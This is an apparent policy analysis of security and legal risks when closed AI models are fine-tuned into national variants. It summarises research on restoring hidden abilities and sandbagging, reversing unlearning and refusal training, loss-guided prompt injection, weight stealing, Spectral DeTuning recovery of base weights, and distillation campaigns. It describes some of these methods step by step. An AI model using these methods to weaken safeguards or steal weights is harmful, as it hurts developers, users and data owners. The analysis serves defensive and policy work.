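Suppose a US developer and a foreign state-owned company tune a model together on US servers, merge the changes into the base weights and store the merged weights in the state-owned company's data center.

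The state company first needs its own government's permission to send any restricted records to the United States. If its engineers only upload examples and test the model's answers, they receive no weights, and under BIS's older opinions the testing isn't an export. If they can open the checkpoints, the developer is releasing the weights to foreign persons and should check for restrictions before it grants access.

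Copying the merged variant to the data center is clearly an export. By default the developer doesn't need a license for the weights, but it must check that no letter covers the model and that the recipient isn't on a US restricted list or subject to the controls on military-intelligence users. The last check takes some care with a state company, because it may also work for the security services. The chip supplier needs a license if the data center is in the UAE. In Singapore, it would need one because the recipient is the state company rather than a US company. BIS could attach model-security conditions to a chip license, which may in practice be its best chance to influence how the state company guards the weights.

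Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends more on where the model is offered than on where the data center is. If the partners use the variant only in the UAE, the Act's duties for model providers don't apply to it. If they offer it in Estonia, the developer must provide documentation if it did the tuning, and the state company must do so if it independently made a modification above the threshold. The published summary of training data may then have to describe the state's records in general terms, which some governments won't like. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a ministry's public assistant would not be exempt.

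Under the guidelines, it is unclear who counts as the modifier when two organizations tune a model together. The developer might write the training code while the state company supplies the data, pays for the computing and puts its name on the product. The phrase "on behalf of the provider" suggests that the developer is responsible, but the Act's definition of a provider also includes anyone who has a model developed and markets it under their own name. The partners can agree in their contract who will prepare the documents, but regulators would not have to treat that partner as the legal provider.

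Under the EU AI Act, if the model poses systemic risk and the developer remains its provider, the developer must protect the infrastructure that holds it, including machines in the state company's building. US law currently has no general security standard for the exported copy. Neither regime expressly requires the partners to tell a regulator when they merge an adapter and create another full copy.

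## Does fine-tuning access leak the base model's capability?

Uploading examples to a tuning service doesn't give a partner the base model's weights, but it can let the partner extract more from the model than ordinary users can. In one test, GPT-4o reproduced long passages of published books after tuning through OpenAI's own service, but only short fragments before. Reconstructing the base weights from several merged variants is also possible, but it requires copies of those variants, each of which is already a capable model.

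"Leak" can mean four losses. A partner might restore abilities that the developer had trained the model not to show. The tuning service might report numbers that reveal something about the model's internals. A thief might combine several merged variants to recover the base model. A partner might also train a competing model on the model's answers. An ordinary customer who only sends queries can already do some of this, so the relevant measure is how much tuning access adds.

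### Suppressed abilities

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge. If that training hides an ability without erasing it, further training could bring it back. This is hard to study in ordinary models because researchers rarely know what a model could do at its best.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around the problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained open models of about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to restore the good answers without the password. Because they could test each model with the password, they knew exactly how much ability there was to restore.

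For code and math, where answers are long, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little to learn from. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password.

Poor examples restored less of the model's ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without showing the model any, was also less reliable. It worked when the locked model got some answers right on its own, but a model trained to imitate one that was very weak at math hardly ever produced a correct solution, so there was almost nothing to reward. A partner who wanted to restore an ability would therefore do best with good examples written by people or models that already have some of it.

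Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic later ran a harder version with a 70-billion-weight Llama model (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team tried to find those two by querying the models and examining their internal activity. After 160 hours of work, it had classified only one of the five correctly. Prompting didn't reliably bring out the hidden performance. When the second team could train the models, one correct example of the test task restored full performance in both underperforming models.

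This is fairly direct evidence that tuning access provides more than query access alone. The second team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because training also raised the scores of some models that weren't hiding anything. That makes it harder for an auditor to tell which models are hiding an ability, but it isn't a problem for a partner who only wants to use the ability.

The training had to be on the right task. Taylor and colleagues could not restore the hidden performance with examples from tests where the models already performed normally, or with general training against refusals. Greenblatt and colleagues found that examples from a subject they had never locked did little. So a labor ministry that tunes a model on letters in dialect probably wouldn't restore a hidden hacking ability by accident.

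Both groups caution that their artificial locks may be easier to open than anything that arises naturally. In a small test with toy models, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as many examples to unlock models locked from the start of training as to unlock models locked afterwards, though the number was still small.

A model's habit of refusing requests seems easier to disturb than a locked ability. Screening training data has failed to prevent this in tests, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that even entirely harmless examples can weaken safety training. A ministry could therefore accidentally end up with a less safe model. They also found that some attacks on older models were much less effective on newer ones, so these results may not hold for a current frontier model.

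Methods for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge haven't solved the problem either. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes a method that lowers a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge. As with earlier methods, the knowledge returned when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. They could suppress it again by applying the same change to the weights after tuning. A developer that keeps the tuned weights could do this before every release, but a partner with its own copy can skip the step or train the knowledge back in.

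### What happened with commercial models

The experiments described so far used open models, most of them with abilities the researchers had hidden. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tuned two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, through their commercial services. Both models normally refuse to recite long passages from copyrighted books. The researchers trained them to expand plot summaries into full passages, using Haruki Murakami's novels as examples, and then gave them summaries of books by more than 30 other authors.

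The researchers asked for each passage 100 times and calculated what share of a book's words the model reproduced in matching stretches of at least five words. Before tuning, GPT-4o averaged about 7%, and its longest match was 26 words. After tuning, it reached 92% for Neil Gaiman's children's novel *Coraline*, and it reproduced more than two thirds of that book in stretches of over 50 words.

*Coraline* was the most extreme case. The average across all the books and models in this part of the study was 49%, and about three quarters of the matching text came in stretches of only five to nine words. Some of these short matches would occur by chance or in any competent paraphrase. The long passages are much better evidence, and the longest was more than 460 words.

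The tuned models can't have learned these passages from the tuning data, which didn't contain them. Liu and colleagues got similar results on the book they tested when they tuned on Virginia Woolf's novels instead of Murakami's, but almost no long passages when they tuned on machine-written stories. Their explanation is that training on text the model has already seen reactivates its memory of other text from the same period of training.

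The researchers could check this with Llama 3.1 405B because its developer, Meta, has published the weights from before and after the model was trained to follow instructions. The earlier version reproduced up to 92% of a book. The later version reproduced only 10% to 25%, but fine-tuning it on Murakami raised that to between 50% and 80%, so instruction training had evidently hidden the text without removing it.

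Some models reproduce books without fine-tuning. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 77% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3, without using any trick to get past the models' safeguards. They recovered 10% or less in most of their other experiments. They counted only long, nearly exact passages, so their percentages can't be compared with those for the tuned models. Still, for Gemini and a very famous book, tuning access adds little to what a plain request already gets, whereas it added a great deal for GPT-4o.

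None of these experiments restored a dangerous skill in a closed frontier model, and reciting a novel is very different from designing a weapon. But the book results show that a customer could undo one kind of suppression through an ordinary commercial service. A similar weakness in the training that suppresses hacking skills would be much more serious. Developers can test current models for this weakness, but outsiders mostly can't.

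Google also kept some protection after tuning. Gemini often returned an empty answer when its output matched a known book, because Google runs a filter for such matches separately from the model. A partner can run the model without such a filter if it has a merged variant, but not if it only uploads data.

When anyone with an account could tune an OpenAI model, a national partner gained no special ability to bring back suppressed text. OpenAI has since decided to close its self-serve tuning platform, so a government with a negotiated tuning contract will have access that most customers no longer get.

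### Numbers that reveal the model

Customers who pay for tuning need to know whether it is working, so services report the training loss, a number that falls as the model gives higher probability to the example answers. Services calculate this loss from the model's internal probabilities, which developers have become reluctant to show.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that detailed probabilities could expose some of a model's weights. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the list has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the 50,000 scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. Someone who collects enough scores can find the length of the list and then work out the last layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

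Carlini and colleagues did this for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, with less than $20 in queries and no tuning access. The method recovered only the last layer, which is a small part of a large model. In a trillion-weight model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and an internal list of 16,384 numbers, the last layer would have about 3.3 billion weights, or 0.3% of the total.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers generally now return probabilities for only a few tokens or for none, and lists Cohere among the exceptions that still returned the full set. That could matter to governments in Japan and South Korea, where large technology companies have built on Cohere's models.

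Labunets and colleagues then showed that Google's tuning service revealed some of the information that developers had removed from their query services. The training loss it reported for Gemini was a noisy but usable measure of how likely the model was to produce a particular text. They used the loss to improve prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content such as a web page or email to make an AI assistant act against its user's wishes. On a standard test, their attacks succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time. Attacks developed on one Gemini model often worked on another.

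The researchers told Google about the attack in November 2024, and in April 2025 Google restricted the service's settings so that customers could no longer match the reported values to individual examples. This blocks the published attack, but any report that helps an honest customer judge a training run still reveals something about the model.

The loss values returned during fine-tuning contain far too little information to reconstruct the base model. If a ministry tunes a model on 50,000 letters and receives one four-byte loss value for each, it gets 200 KB in total. A trillion-weight model takes up 1 TB, which is five million times as much.

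Training signals are a greater threat to other users of the model than to the secrecy of the weights. An Estonian school assistant and an Emirati government assistant could run on the same base model with different adapters. If someone in one country used training signals to find a prompt injection against their own version, it might also work on the other. Attacks have transferred between Gemini models, which makes this plausible, although Labunets and colleagues didn't test different adapters on one base. A developer could avoid most of the risk by running the training itself and giving the government only an overall score.

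### Recovering the base from several variants

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows that a thief with several merged variants can recover the base weights without any of the adapters, using a method called Spectral DeTuning.

Imagine a base model with only three weights, 5, 2 and 7. Three countries each have a variant in which tuning changed one weight.

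| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Variant B | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Variant C | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 5.33 | 2.67 | 6 |
| Majority | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The average is wrong in all three columns, but the majority value in each gives the base model. Two variants would not be enough, because a thief with only A and B would see a 6 and a 5 in the first column and couldn't tell which was the original.

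In real tuning, LoRA usually changes every number in a matrix, so no value has a majority across the variants. Variant i has the matrix W + B<sub>i</sub>A<sub>i</sub>, where W is the same for all the variants and each change B<sub>i</sub>A<sub>i</sub> has a low rank. The thief instead has to find one matrix W that leaves a low-rank remainder when subtracted from every variant.

Spectral DeTuning finds it by going back and forth between two estimates:

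1. Take the average of the variants as a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each variant. What remains is a mixture of that variant's real change and the error in the guess. Keep only the closest matrix of the right rank, which serves as an estimate of B<sub>i</sub>A<sub>i</sub>.
3. Subtract each estimated change from its variant and average the results to get a better guess at W.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops improving.

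The thief can handle each matrix separately, without training data and without running the model. Matrices that the developer didn't tune are identical in every variant, so they need no work.

Horwitz and colleagues got better results when they started with a lower rank than the true one and raised it whenever progress stalled. A thief wouldn't have to know the true rank in advance, because it can be estimated from the variants. Subtracting one variant from another cancels the base weights W and leaves the difference between two low-rank changes. The rank of that difference is at most the sum of their ranks. By comparing many pairs, Horwitz and colleagues worked out the individual ranks correctly in hundreds of tests.

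The method was tested on the image classifier ViT, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the language model Mistral-7B. Ordinary users had posted the Stable Diffusion variants on a public website. The table shows the typical squared error per weight, so smaller numbers are better.

| Model | Variants | Rank of changes | Error of a single variant | Error of the average | Error after Spectral DeTuning |
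|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | 16 | 10<sup>-4.6</sup> | 10<sup>-5.2</sup> | 10<sup>-15.9</sup> |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 32 | 10<sup>-6.9</sup> | 10<sup>-7.5</sup> | 10<sup>-17.8</sup> |
| Mistral-7B, tuned on example conversations | 12 | 64 | 10<sup>-8.7</sup> | 10<sup>-9.3</sup> | 10<sup>-16.5</sup> |
| Mistral-7B, also trained on human preferences | 8 | 64 | 10<sup>-9.9</sup> | 10<sup>-10.8</sup> | 10<sup>-22.1</sup> |

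A squared error of 10<sup>-16</sup> means a typical weight is off by about 0.00000001, which makes no practical difference. The recovered Mistral gave answers very similar to the original's. Recovering it took less than five minutes on a cluster of ordinary desktop GPUs.

The method requires the thief to have the full weights of several merged variants of the same base, and querying the models doesn't provide those weights. A variant of a different base is easy to spot and discard because its difference from the rest isn't low-rank. Horwitz and colleagues left open whether anyone can do the same with fully fine-tuned models, and expect that to be the hardest case.

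Higher ranks also make recovery harder. In one set of tests on ViT, the error rose from 10<sup>-13.5</sup> at rank 16 to 10<sup>-4.8</sup> at rank 32, which is about as bad as not using the method. More variants can make recovery easier, since each adds a constraint on W.

Nobody has published a test of the method on anything close to a frontier model. Size may not be much of an obstacle, because the method works on one matrix at a time. A rank-16 change is also a smaller part of a matrix with 16,384 rows than a rank-64 change is of Mistral's matrices, which should make recovery easier. But a developer might store the merged weights at one byte each, and such coarse rounding would presumably blur the pattern the method depends on.

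### What recovery adds to the theft

Horwitz and colleagues were mainly worried about safety. If a company published several variants of a model and used LoRA to safety-train each one, someone could recover the model as it was before that training, as the researchers did in their experiment with Mistral.

With national variants, though, the developer would normally train the general model to be safe first and then adapt it for each country. Every variant would contain the same safety training, and the method would treat it as part of W. In the example with three weights, if all the variants had a 6 in the first position, the majority value would be 6 whatever the original value was. The thief would recover the developer's general model with its safeguards included, and would still have to train them away.

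Recovering the base model would be a modest gain for a thief with eight merged variants, who already has eight capable models. It would remove each country's political or cultural changes and might restore some skills that the tuning had damaged. It would also provide the exact base that a stolen adapter needs.

Recovery of the base weights W might harm the countries more than the developer. A thief who subtracts W from a stolen variant gets the changes made by that country's training. Having the base could also make it easier to extract memorized state records from all of the stolen variants.

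A state might keep a separate merged variant for each of eight ministries in the same data center, which would give an insider enough variants to attempt the recovery. Stealing one variant from each of eight countries would take more work. The developer's own servers might hold even more variants, but someone who can copy files there could probably take the base model directly.

### Training a rival on the answers

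Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so it doesn't require access to weights or a tuning service. Companies often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. It becomes a leak when a customer uses it to copy a model's abilities against the developer's wishes.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the developers got access through resellers that spread their traffic over many accounts.

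| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and other technical traces. In some cases, it says, other firms had seen the same activity. It also reports that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

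Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write replies a censor would accept to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. This resembles the making of a national version. If Anthropic is right, a government that wanted a chatbot with a particular political line could get training examples through ordinary queries and use them to tune an open model.

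Little independent evidence supports the account. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, treats it as an accusation in a long argument over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic published totals and described its methods, but did not publish the records outsiders would need to check them. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since it supports export controls on chips and argues in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. The specific numbers and the claimed help from other companies make the account more credible than a bare allegation, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the rival models improved.

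If Claude's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million of them would total 16 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 20 trillion that a large model might be trained on. That much text alone would get a developer nowhere near a frontier model. But distillation on this scale could be very useful for adding particular skills to a model that is already good, which fits the focus on coding and tools.

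None of this requires tuning access. A national partner might still be better placed to do it than an ordinary customer, because it has a legitimate reason to send many queries. The fraudulent accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each. A public assistant that answers 100,000 questions a day would pass 16 million exchanges in just over five months, under a single contract and without arousing suspicion.

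Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts on a narrow subject, but a labor ministry's assistant would produce those too. The content of the prompts would be a better clue. Questions about holiday pay are of little use for training a rival model, so a sudden increase in programming tasks from the ministry should stand out. But the developer might not be able to see the traffic if the variant runs on machines in the partner's country.

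### What each form of access gives a partner

An adapter file given to a partner is far too small to contain the base weights in any form, at 3.9 GB for a trillion-weight model. It does show the dimensions of every matrix that the developer tuned. Companies often keep these dimensions secret, but they wouldn't help a competitor much in building an equally good model.

In the table below, each partner can also send queries to the tuned model.

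| The partner can | What this adds to ordinary queries | What the partner still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Upload training data | A chance to restore suppressed text or abilities, and to weaken refusals | Any weights, and any way to switch off the developer's separate filters |
| See training signals | Hints about how likely the model is to produce a given text, which can help in attacking other users' assistants | Any weights |
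| Hold an adapter | The dimensions of the tuned matrices, and the changes made for the country, which may include memorized records | The base model, without which the adapter can't run |
| Hold a merged variant | A complete model to run, retrain or distill without supervision | The exact base weights, unless the partner also has the adapter or several low-rank variants |

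## How many more copies must be protected, and how much risk do they add?

If ten countries each host a closed model and a merged national variant, they could easily hold 80 complete copies of the weights in total, compared with four for one central service that uses adapters. Adapters avoid the extra copies made for localization, but each country that hosts the model still needs its own copies of the base weights. The risk of theft probably depends more on the number of sites than on the number of files, because each site has its own administrators, keys and guards, and a thief only has to get past those at one site.

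### Models, copies and sites

To work out what it has to protect in "ten national versions," a security team needs to know how many different models exist, how many full copies of them are stored, and how many custody sites hold those copies. Two copies in one building under the same administrators and keys are at one site, while a backup in another city with its own guards is at a second.

Suppose ten countries each use the developer's global model and a variant of their own, as the UAE would under the plan Albergotti described. Each country keeps the current and previous versions of both, and makes one backup of everything. With two versions of the global model and two of each country's variant, there are 22 different models.

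A country that hosts merged variants has two models in two versions, each with a backup, which makes eight full copies. If it uses adapters instead, it has four full copies of the global model and four small adapter files. If the developer runs everything centrally, all ten countries can share four copies of the global model.

| Arrangement | Full copies | Adapter files | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
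| Merged variants in each country | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Adapters in each country | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Merged variants at one central site | 44 | 0 | 1 |
| Adapters at one central site | 4 | 40 | 1 |

Merging adds 40 full copies, no matter where the models run. Hosting in ten countries adds 36, whether or not the engineers merge. In the two arrangements with local hosting, the developer would also keep its own copies at home, so the total number of copies would be slightly higher, spread across 11 sites.

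### Checkpoints, test copies and memory

The table leaves out the checkpoints that engineers save during training. If they fully fine-tune all 20 variants in the example and keep three checkpoints from each run, they have another 60 full copies. Those checkpoints may be usable models. Microsoft says that pausing a tuning job on its Azure service creates a checkpoint that the customer can deploy after a safety evaluation. Adapter training can leave just as many checkpoints, but each one only needs to contain the adapter.

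Engineers also make copies for testing. One test copy of each country's newest variant adds ten more full copies if the variants are merged.

Every running instance of a model is also a working copy, because a server has to load the weights into memory before it can answer anything. If each of the ten countries runs only the current version, merged variants need at least 20 instances, one of the global model and one of the national variant in each country. Adapters need at least ten, because both products can run on the same base. At a central site, the minimum is 11 with merged variants and one with adapters. A busy service would run many more.

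These copies disappear when the power goes off, but until then an attacker on the same machine may be able to read them. In January 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw called LeftoverLocals that let a malicious program extract private data from GPU memory. RAND notes that the data might include model weights.

A cloud service can also put copies in places the customer didn't expect. Microsoft warns Azure customers that it may copy tuned weights to another region if they choose global training, and it offers regional training, in Sweden for example, to those who can't accept this. It gives a similar warning about its global option for running tuned models, which costs less than the standard regional service and later became the default for new tuned models. Microsoft tunes these models with LoRA, so it probably copies adapters rather than full models.

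RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes taking them from extra, less secure copies. These may be backups or researchers' local copies that the security team doesn't know about or hasn't protected properly, or forgotten files left over from training. RAND's examples involve other kinds of data. For instance, attackers got into backups of Uber's user databases, which were kept in a less secure environment outside its main service.

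According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for a secure register of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights. It also requires developers to prevent unauthorized copying to devices they don't manage. But if a state runs the data center, the developer can register only the copies it knows about.

### Why sites matter more than files

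Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from any given site. This figure is illustrative, because there are far too few known leaks to estimate a yearly rate. In 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked.

If the sites are independent, the chance that none of the ten has a theft in a year is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 81.7%, so the chance of at least one theft is 18.3%. The number of files at each site doesn't affect the calculation, because a thief who gets one full copy has the model.

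| Sites, with an assumed yearly chance of theft at each | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| One site at 2% | 2.0% |
| Ten sites at 2% | 18.3% |
| Nine sites at 2% and one at 10% | 25.0% |
| Twenty sites at 2% | 33.2% |

The last row shows the counts if each country keeps its backup in a second city in case of fire. The number of files stays the same, but the number of sites doubles.

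A single weak site makes a large difference. Cutting the risk at the 10% site to 2% would reduce the total from 25.0% to 18.3%. To get a similar improvement without changing that site, the developer would have to halve the risk at all nine others.

The state that hosts a site could make it less secure. RAND mostly considers foreign governments that try to steal weights secretly, but it warns that protecting weights will be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil. Its list of attacks also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, which a developer can do little about from abroad.

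The sites wouldn't really be independent either. Ten national data centers would probably run much the same software from the same developer, so one flaw might let an attacker into all of them. Governments with large hacking programs look for flaws in widely used software because they can reuse them with little extra work, although each use risks revealing the flaw. The WannaCry ransomware, which spread through a flaw of this kind, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

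If half of each site's 2% risk comes from a flaw common to all ten sites and half from local failures, the chance of at least one theft falls to about 10.5%, because the common flaw is one event instead of ten. But there is a 1% chance that thieves could enter every site at once, which would almost never happen if the sites' risks were independent. They could then take ten countries' variants, along with any state records the variants had memorized, and would have enough merged variants to try to recover the exact base model.

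The calculation also assumes that somebody attacks every site. A group with the resources for only one attempt a year would have a 2% chance of success against ten equally strong sites, the same as against one. But if one of the ten is weaker, with a 10% chance of being breached, a well-informed group will attack that one, and its chance of success will be 10% rather than the ten-site average of 2.8%. More sites therefore add risk by leading to more attempts and by letting attackers pick the weakest one.

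### The sites a developer already has

A closed model's weights may already be stored at more than one site before national versions add copies. In a 2023 statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said it distributed its unreleased weights only to Microsoft, but did not say how many buildings held them. Microsoft says it may process queries to a "global" deployment in any Azure region where it has installed the model.

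If every site has the same 2% yearly chance of theft, going from one site to 11 raises the overall yearly chance from 2% to 19.9%. Going from 30 sites to 40 raises it by less, from 45.5% to 55.4%. A developer could fairly argue that ten national sites are a modest addition to a network it already has to defend.

But a 45% yearly chance of theft seems too high given how few leaks are publicly known, even allowing for undiscovered thefts. The yearly risk at each of a large cloud company's sites may be much lower than 2%. If it were only 0.1% at each of the 30 existing sites, their combined risk would be 3.0%, and adding ten national sites at 2% each would raise the total to 20.7%. So the developer's argument works only if the new sites are about as secure as the old ones, and no public data show whether they would be.

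### Forty more files in the same building

By similar reasoning, 44 copies in one well-guarded building should be hardly more dangerous than four. An intruder who gets past the guards and obtains the keys needs only one copy, and deleting 40 of them wouldn't strengthen the doors or reduce the number of administrators. A developer that hosts every variant itself could therefore treat merging them as a question of storage space and speed rather than security.

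This argument is good as long as all 44 copies have the same protection. But separate teams might tune and test the variants for different countries, and each might need its own tools and permissions. RAND points out that weights can be stolen from a less secure copy even when the rest of the security system is comprehensive. If every copy had a 0.1% yearly chance of ending up somewhere with poor protection, the chance that at least one did would be 0.4% with four copies and 4.3% with 44. That is about a tenfold increase, but in percentage points it is much smaller than the increase from adding ten sites at 2%.

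Someone who steals a variant trained on Estonia's court files might also learn about those files, which they couldn't do from the global model. So even if forty extra copies add little to the developer's risk, they can still matter to the governments whose data went into them.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, based on interviews with about 30 experts, recommends centralizing all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other forms of security. The report describes five security levels (SLs), according to the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

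| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main recommendations for storing weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights and log access to them |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Keep weights only on servers, and prevent or search for unapproved copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Use a few centrally managed locations and dedicated machines |
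| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolate the storage and limit in hardware how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use a completely isolated network, except for weights in production |

None of this rules out national hosting. At SL3, copying the full weights to a new data center requires separate approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and they also fix the number of copies in advance. A developer's sales team therefore couldn't promise local hosting to ten governments before the copies were approved. OpenAI's published security commitments for partner countries don't state a limit on the number of copies or sites.

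A model is only as safe as its least protected copy. If the developer's own center meets SL4 and one national site meets SL2, a crime syndicate that could never break into the center may be able to break into the national site. Some security measures also have to account for all the sites together. One of RAND's SL3 options lets approved staff run any code on the weights but limits total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. If ten sites with the same base model each allowed 1%, insiders working together could take a different part from each and collect 10% a year. In two and a half years they would have a quarter of the weights, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of some models might provide dangerous capabilities.

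The experts agreed fairly closely about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined top-tier state. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorized access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number is very small, perhaps in the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

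Keeping the group of custodians small would be difficult across ten countries. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from an industry task force, would let only people with the highest clearance enter the protected areas without an escort, and would require them to enter in pairs. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, so a site with two custodians always on duty would need about ten, and ten sites would need about a hundred.

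The draft standard also requires the machines with direct access to the weights to be in a "weight enclave" inside a single facility. A developer can have several enclaves, but every facility must meet all the SL5 requirements, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that any long-distance network link could withstand attacks by the most capable states. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and stress that developers can't add some of the necessary features, such as specially constructed buildings, at short notice.

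Their design is mainly for a developer's internal research and has no outside network connection, so it wouldn't suit a labor ministry's public assistant. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) comes closer to what a government might want. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run finished models. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, but the 2026 report argues that developers and governments could build these facilities with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use, so a defense ministry's variant might qualify. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the US think tank IFP, proposes a national effort to bring American AI systems up to that level.

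In July 2026, RAND also extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this knowledge is scattered through code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can give some of it away in a short conversation. Weights are easier to protect because they are large files that a developer can keep in a few places, but national hosting gives up part of that advantage by adding places where the weights are kept.

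### Keeping the variants up to date

The number of copies also grows over time. OpenAI's local service in the UAE moved from GPT-5.2 to the GPT-5.6 family within about three months, so a variant tuned from GPT-5.2 would already have been out of date. Microsoft lists the models that customers can tune by dated version, such as GPT-4o mini of July 18, 2024, and customers must tune again for each new version.

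If a developer releases a new base model every six months and ten countries each want a version of every release, somebody has to produce 20 new variants a year. Each needs training, a language check and safety tests. If the risk evaluations that OpenAI has promised to run before deployment cover variants, that adds 20 evaluations a year.

Old variants remain in storage until someone deletes them. On Azure, customers pay by the hour to run a tuned model, but Microsoft stores an unused one for free. A ministry may want to keep last year's assistant in case the new one disappoints, or to show a court how the old one answered a citizen's question. If the ten countries in the example kept every version for three years, each would have six versions instead of two, and together they would have 240 full copies instead of 80. A central service with adapters would have 12.

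A three-year-old model is less attractive to a thief, especially if open models have caught up with it. But the records it memorized may be just as sensitive, and the staff who guard it may have stopped paying attention. A developer that hosts the variants can take old ones out of service by retiring their base model, but it can't do that to files on a state's own machines.

Old and scattered copies are also harder to repair. Suppose testers discover a phrasing that gets the global model to help with a cyberattack. If a filter outside the model can catch it, the developer must update the software at every site. If the fix requires changing the weights, the developer must correct the global model and then update 20 variants. Engineers could try adding the same correction to each merged variant, much as researchers suppressed hazardous knowledge again after fine-tuning. An adapter might keep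 working on the corrected base, or it might weaken the correction. In either case, engineers would have to test every variant, because tuning can undo safety training.

At a central site, the developer can install the fix as soon as it passes the tests, but with copies in ten countries, the developer may need ten sets of administrators to cooperate. If each country had a 95% chance of installing a fix within a month (again only an illustration), the chance that all ten did would be about 60%. The backups need the fix too, because a country that restores an unfixed backup after a breakdown will bring back the flaw.

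The same problem affects the software that protects the weights. For SL2, RAND suggests that production systems install security updates within 21 days. Many organizations take far longer. Between 2015 and 2018, the SamSam ransomware was still getting into computers through flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. Once a developer has sent a patch to ten countries, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, then look for a site that hasn't installed it.

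The best-protected sites may be among the slowest to update. RAND lists fixed software and limited connectivity among the operating constraints of its secure data centers. Under the draft SL5 standard, someone would probably have to carry a complete set of corrected weights from the developer's enclave to each country on an encrypted drive.

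## Which measures reduce the exposure, and what do they cost the country?

A country can avoid most of the exposure by leaving the weights unchanged, or by letting the developer host a small adapter. If it requires the model to run within its borders, confidential computing can stop local administrators from copying the weights, but researchers with physical access to the machine have broken this kind of hardware, and the host always has physical access. Nearly every measure also makes the country more dependent on the developer.

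### Retrieval and prompts instead of training

A ministry that relies on a prompt and a document store creates no new weights to steal, and no model memorizes its records. If a court orders the ministry to remove a document, it deletes the file. The software can also check what each official is cleared to read before it fetches anything.

The retrieved passages still have to reach the model, so if it runs abroad, confidential passages go abroad with each question. A country can avoid this by hosting the general model, but that creates another full copy to protect. The search software can run locally too. For sites with no outside connection, Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* lists a model that helps software match documents by meaning in over 100 languages.

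The country gives up influence over how the model writes and reasons. A prompt may not produce a convincing dialect, and the assistant's behavior can shift whenever the developer updates the model.

### An adapter that the developer trains and hosts

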